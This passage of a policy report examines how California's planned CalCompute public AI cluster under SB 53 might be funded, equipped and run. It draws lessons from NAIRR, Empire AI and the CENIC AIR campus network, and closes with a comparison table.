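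But old chips have stayed useful for longer than many people expected. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that universities there still get valuable work out of V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has contracts running into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rental price of H100s rose 22 per cent in the month to early September. That is evidence against the investor Michael Burry's argument that technology companies overstate how long their chips will last. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, suggests in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the popularity of open models keeps older GPUs in demand because the models run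 cheaply on them.

A chip bought in 2028 may still lose value, because a shortage can end. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in November 2026 that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60 per cent in a year, but that some analysts attributed the rise to tight credit (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*).

Ageing hardware matters less for CalCompute's likely users than for companies. A company racing to release the best model can't use five-year-old GPUs, but a student fine-tuning a small model can, although the older chips use more electricity for the same work. A slow start also does little harm in itself, since a state that buys later gets newer chips. Choosing a particular chip years before delivery, or spending the whole budget at once, would be harmful. The consortium could avoid both by specifying the work the cluster must do and recommending purchases in stages, say a fifth of the machines each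 year. It would also have to budget for newer chips. In late November 2026 the implied rental price of a B200, two generations after the A100, was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

### Who would pay

On the assumptions above, a 1,000-GPU cluster would cost $12 million a year. The General Fund, which would spend $251 billion in 2026–27, could easily cover that, and even a cluster ten times larger would take about 0.05 per cent of it. But legislators do not seem to have provided even the $2.5 million for planning, and the cluster would need money every year.

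California's finances look better than they are. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* attributes much of the state's recent strength to taxes linked to the AI industry. Expected General Fund revenue over three years rose by $18 billion between January and the final budget, yet the caucus still points to annual deficits of $8 billion to $18 billion in later years. The caucus is in opposition and its account is partisan, but the worry is reasonable, because California relies heavily on income tax from people whose pay and investment gains depend on the stock market. 星島日報 reported that by 22 November Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since their October high. This is a problem for CalCompute because the state is richest when GPUs are scarce and expensive. If the boom ended, GPUs would probably get cheaper just as the money to buy them ran out.

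If the University of California hosted the cluster, it might have to pay some of the cost. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations could not say how much, but its analysts thought donations might offset the cost "to some extent". The university received more than $500 million in new ongoing state support in 2026–27, but CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reports that the university's campuses and hospitals say they are $46 billion short for buildings and other infrastructure. Students and faculty have complained of air conditioners that fail in heat waves. A campus in that position might not want to host GPUs, which need constant cooling, without a promise of money to run them.

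The university, as host, could accept private donations. These suit the purchase of the cluster better than its running costs, because donors like to fund things that can carry their name and seldom pay for electricity. Companies might also give credits for their own cloud services, as Oracle did for one group at the NSF workshop, which received $70,000 worth. Credits would help users but would not build the owned platform that the law requires.

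Bonds are the usual way to pay for large public projects. The state borrows, typically with voters' approval, and repays the money with interest from the General Fund. In 2026 two bond measures for higher education failed in the legislature. Wiener's proposal, $12 billion for science grants to universities and other research organisations, passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly. CalMatters reports that some legislators feared it would hurt an $11 billion housing bond on the same ballot. The second measure, for university buildings, failed after the governor's Department of Finance concluded that future budgets had no room to repay it. The university can issue its own bonds, but it repays them from its annual budget. Long-term bonds are a bad match for chips, because taxpayers could still be repaying them decades after the machines were scrapped. They would make more sense for a data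 centre and its power supply.

User fees could cover part of the cost. At 70 per cent utilisation, the example cluster would have to charge about $1.96 per GPU-hour to break even. A research group would then pay about $5,600 to use four GPUs for a month, which is cheap by market standards but unaffordable for a group with no compute budget. Charging only some users is more plausible. If start-ups took a fifth of the hours in use and paid the advertised market price of $3.53, they would bring in about $4.3 million a year, enough to cover the assumed running costs. Academics could then use the cluster for free, but would get a fifth fewer hours than if they had it to themselves.

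The remaining source of money is the AI industry, through GovOps' proposed surcharge on developers' verification fees. Unlike donors, companies required to pay could not threaten to withdraw their money, but the surcharge could be challenged as a tax. California's constitution treats many charges that pay for general public benefits as taxes, and new taxes need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A surcharge that paid for a cluster open to biologists and start-ups would be easier to challenge on these grounds than one that paid only for testing the models of the companies charged.

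## What NAIRR, Empire AI and California's universities show about running public compute

CalCompute's planners would have to recommend who owns the machines, who hosts them, who may apply for time, how to choose among applicants and who pays. Other public programmes have already made these choices. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme, mostly arranges access to machines that other organisations own. Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions, buys its own machines and keeps them on one campus. CENIC AIR, a California network, links GPUs that individual colleges own.

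### NAIRR borrows most of what it offers

NAIRR began with a plan, as CalCompute is supposed to. Congress ordered the plan in 2020, and a federal task force delivered it in January 2023, estimating that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has not provided that money, but in January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot with resources that agencies and companies were willing to share.

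AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* lists 14 federal agencies and 26 companies and non-profits as participants. They contributed time on supercomputers and commercial clouds, along with models, data and software licences. NSF also paid for some new hardware. *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities* (Bruch, 2024) describes a $5.3 million award that added 34 servers, each with four H100s, to a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), part of the University of California San Diego. If the whole award went on servers, each GPU cost about $39,000. That is close to the top of GMI Cloud's price range, so $40 million is a safer planning figure for 1,000 GPUs than $25 million.

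To apply, a researcher at a US institution picks a machine from the programme's list, describes the project and estimates how much compute it needs. Reviewers consider proposals every month, and successful projects get 12 months of access, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The same page says requests that arrive by the 15th get a decision by the end of the month, while NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the end of the following month. Either is quick for a public grant, but the later date can mean a six-week wait, which is long for a student with a conference deadline. Newcomers to AI also have little basis for estimating how much compute they need, and Texas Tech University's training slides, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), cover resource estimates under common reasons for rejection.

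The NAIRR pilot's 2024 call for proposals listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy among its focus areas, along with cancer treatment, agriculture and climate, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). CalCompute's operators could restore some of the priority for safety research that legislators removed from SB 1047 by listing it in their own call for proposals. This would not require a change to the law, but later operators could remove it just as easily.

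Allen and Taufer report that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. That is a respectable number for a programme that owns little, but a small one for a country with thousands of colleges.

Relying on donations lets companies decide what to give and for how long. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, point out that large technology companies have little reason to supply people who might compete with them. They also note that independent evaluation of companies' models depends on access to advanced computing platforms. Donated compute may therefore be least dependable for research that donors would rather not see. A team that builds its project on one company's cloud may also find it expensive to leave.

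NAIRR has some protection against donor influence. Applicants go through the programme's review instead of asking a company directly, and there are so many contributors that no single donor can shut the programme down. Donors probably have more influence over which tools researchers learn to use than over which projects go ahead. A fully owned platform, which SB 53 requires, would reduce donor influence further, but nobody could use it until the state had bought it. By contrast, NSF opened a general call for proposals within four months of launching the NAIRR pilot.

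### A permanent office without a permanent law

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, 2026). NSF kept it going and in September 2026 awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which SDSC leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's job is to run a single national portal, support and train users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

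The award averages $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's listing of the grant, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it does not cover research or the purchase of infrastructure. NSF is paying this much only to coordinate machines that others provide, so CalCompute's planners should expect coordination to be a real cost too.

The NAIRR pilot has little legal basis beyond NSF's general power to fund research, and no statute obliges NSF to continue it. The pilot grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. The bill's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (House Science Committee, 2026), would require NSF to establish NAIRR if the NSF director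 judged the pilot successful, but it does not authorise any particular sum. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes another proposal in Congress, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would make NAIRR permanent and override many state AI laws. Such a law might weaken SB 53's safety duties but would give Californian researchers a more secure source of compute. It would be less likely to affect CalCompute, because buying computers for state universities isn't regulation.

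### Empire AI bought first

New York did things in a different order. Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024 with more than $400 million in funding: up to $275 million in public money and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors. The founders were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science. Legislators approved the state's money that spring, and the first machine, Alpha, was running at the University at Buffalo before the end of the year.

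Alpha was small, with about a hundred H100s at launch. In 2025 the state added $90 million, and the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai joined. The consortium also moved ahead with Beta, a much more powerful machine that uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Buying in stages let researchers start work on Alpha while the consortium prepared Beta, and let the consortium spend the later funding on newer chips.

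New York's universities had agreed to take part before the legislature voted, a campus was ready to host the cluster, and private donors had committed money. California lacks all three, and SB 53 leaves them to a consortium that would dissolve after submitting its report. Planning first is more careful, and a good report could prevent an expensive mistake, but this approach doesn't create a group of institutions with money at stake and a reason to keep asking for more.

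Empire AI owns its machines but still depends on the industry. According to Taufer and colleagues, Nvidia has about 80 per cent of the AI chip market, and a few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold more than two-thirds of the global cloud market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to NAIRR in 2021 partly because public money for compute could strengthen those companies. The objection also applies to CalCompute, because two-thirds of the five-year spending on the example cluster of 1,000 GPUs would go on hardware, much of it probably from Nvidia.

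Supporters of public compute can answer that researchers who rent GPUs also pay for Nvidia's chips, plus a cloud company's margin. Owning the GPUs removes that margin and protects users from sudden price rises. The state could also specify the work the machines must do and let chip makers compete for the order, although much existing AI software runs best on Nvidia's hardware and adapting it to other chips takes engineers' time. None of this would reduce Nvidia's dominance, because an order for 1,000 GPUs is far too small. The criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that CalCompute would "dilute" a concentrated market, but it weakens the case for giving researchers access much less.

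### Sharing out the time

NAIRR's reviewers judge each proposal separately, which makes sense for projects that would use a large part of a machine but is wasteful for small ones. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, an experiment that needs 153 GPU-hours uses about $420 of compute, and the time spent writing and reviewing the proposal could easily cost more.

ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on national research computers, deals with this with a tiered system. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers can get a small amount quickly for a first project, and only large requests go through competitive review. Even with tiers, the most research-intensive universities still dominate use. A quick form helps people who know the programme exists and have someone to show them how to use it. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, so California may have to copy the method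 rather than rely on the programme.

Empire AI divides computing time among its member institutions, and researchers apply through their own. Universities are easier to persuade to contribute because they know what they will get in return, but a good project at one campus may wait while another campus leaves part of its share unused. Researchers outside the member institutions generally need a partner inside one. The state and city university systems bring in dozens of public campuses, so the arrangement excludes fewer people than it otherwise might, but start-ups have no obvious way to get access.

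Charging users is another way to ration computing time. The CREATE AI Act would let NSF charge for NAIRR as long as it kept a free tier and research remained the main purpose. NSF could set different fees for different users and sell extra time at cost. Small businesses would be eligible only if they had received federal funding, or if NSF and the White House science office added a wider category. CalCompute could adopt a similar fee schedule if it charged start-ups.

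Tiers look like the best starting point for CalCompute, with some computing time reserved for campuses that do less research. Tiers would not make room for large training runs, which need most of the chips at once. The operators could set aside a few weeks a year for one or two such runs and give other users notice, so that nobody has a deadline during those weeks.

### What California's campuses already have

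Bruch (2026), in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*, reports that by March 2026 CENIC AIR already had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses of the University of California, the California State University and the community colleges. CENIC is a non-profit that runs a high-speed network for the state's schools and universities. Colleges buy the machines and keep them on campus, while CENIC and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) handle operations, security and user support. SDSC's director, Frank Würthwein, argues that most colleges could never afford such a team: only 14 of the state's more than 400 degree-granting institutions are research-intensive universities.

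CENIC AIR has about as many GPUs as the example cluster, but the links between campuses are too slow for them to train one large model together. The network suits teaching and small experiments, which can run on a single server or a few in the same room. The GPU total also does not distinguish new chips from old ones.

Other machines serve particular groups. San Diego State University used a federal grant of about $992,000 for a system with 18 GPU servers, initially for four campuses and eventually for the whole California State University, according to Campus Technology's *San Diego State Establishing New High-Performance Computing Center* (2024). Fresno State has launched a centre for food and agriculture with SDSC and an industry partner. SDSC, which also runs the machine that NSF expanded for NAIRR, is the obvious candidate to host CalCompute, or at least to help run it, but giving it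 another job would make the state depend heavily on one organisation.

A CalMatters story republished in November 2026 by inewsource, a San Diego newsroom, reported that the University of California was considering its own data centres and in-house alternatives to commercial chatbots, but had made no formal proposal. The California State University was in "initial conversations" with the other two systems about working together. The University of California had also just announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

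The community colleges have gone furthest. California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* asks the state for $21 million in 2027–28 to extend CENIC AIR to all 116 colleges. The request includes $9 million in one-time funding for hardware and $12 million a year for power, hosting, staff, maintenance and training. Because the yearly costs would exceed the hardware cost, planning a public cluster means budgeting for operations as well as chips.

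The colleges say that this would cost a fraction of what commercial services charge, which is plausible. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, licences for the 2.2 million community college students would cost $264 million a year. This comparison overstates the savings, because $21 million would not buy a service as capable as ChatGPT for that many people at once.

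### Add, coordinate or duplicate?

The colleges want hardware to run trained models, such as tutoring programs, rather than to train new ones, so their plan would overlap little with a research cluster. It also would not compete directly for the same money, because it would draw on funds that the state constitution reserves for schools and community colleges. But a legislator who sees this request alongside one for CalCompute could fairly ask why the state should pay to plan public compute when SDSC and CENIC already run some.

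The existing network lacks a large group of modern GPUs in one place. CalCompute could fill that gap, but buying another thousand GPUs for small jobs would mostly duplicate CENIC AIR. Long enough queues might justify that purchase, though extending a network that already has staff and users would probably be cheaper. Because SB 53 leaves open who would own the platform, the consortium could also propose a new central cluster with a single application system that also covers spare capacity on the campuses.

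Duplication of NAIRR is a limited concern because the national programme leaves plenty of demand in California unmet. The state has about 12 per cent of the US population, so its proportionate share of the pilot's 900 teams and educators would be a little over 100 in two and a half years. California also can't control whether NSF continues the programme. The CREATE AI Act lists state governments among NAIRR's possible suppliers, so CalCompute could contribute some of its computing time to the national pool, but taxpayers might object to funding researchers in other states while Californians waited.

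Federal funding now encourages institutions within a state to coordinate. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs. Under *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), each hub would typically receive $4 million to $12 million over five years for staff, training and coordination, but its members must find the money for the computers. NSF will make only one award per state or region. Only colleges, universities and certain non-profits may apply, so GovOps could not bid alone.

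The programme would pay for much of the "human expertise" that SB 53 requires. Applicants must show that they already have suitable machines or are acquiring them. CENIC AIR's members could do so, but CalCompute's planners could not. The first deadline was 4 November 2026 and the next is 3 November 2027. NSF also accepts proposals for planning grants. Such a grant might pay for some of the work that the Legislature hasn't funded, but it would not bring SB 53's CalCompute section into force.

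| | NAIRR | Empire AI | CENIC AIR | CalCompute under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Agencies, universities and companies that contribute machines | The consortium | Individual colleges | "Fully owned" platform, but no owner named |
| **Host** | Many sites; operations centre led from San Diego | University at Buffalo | More than 20 California campuses | University of California, if possible |
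| **Users** | US researchers and educators | Researchers at member institutions | Participating campuses | Consortium to recommend |
| **Choice of projects** | Monthly review of proposals | Through member institutions | Through participating campuses | Consortium to recommend |
| **Funding** | Federal agencies and donated resources | State, universities and private donors | Colleges buy hardware; $21 million state request pending | Consortium to recommend; university may accept donations if it hosts |
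| **Position in late 2026** | Moving from pilot to permanent programme, without its own statute | In operation since 2024 | In operation | No appointed consortium and no machines |
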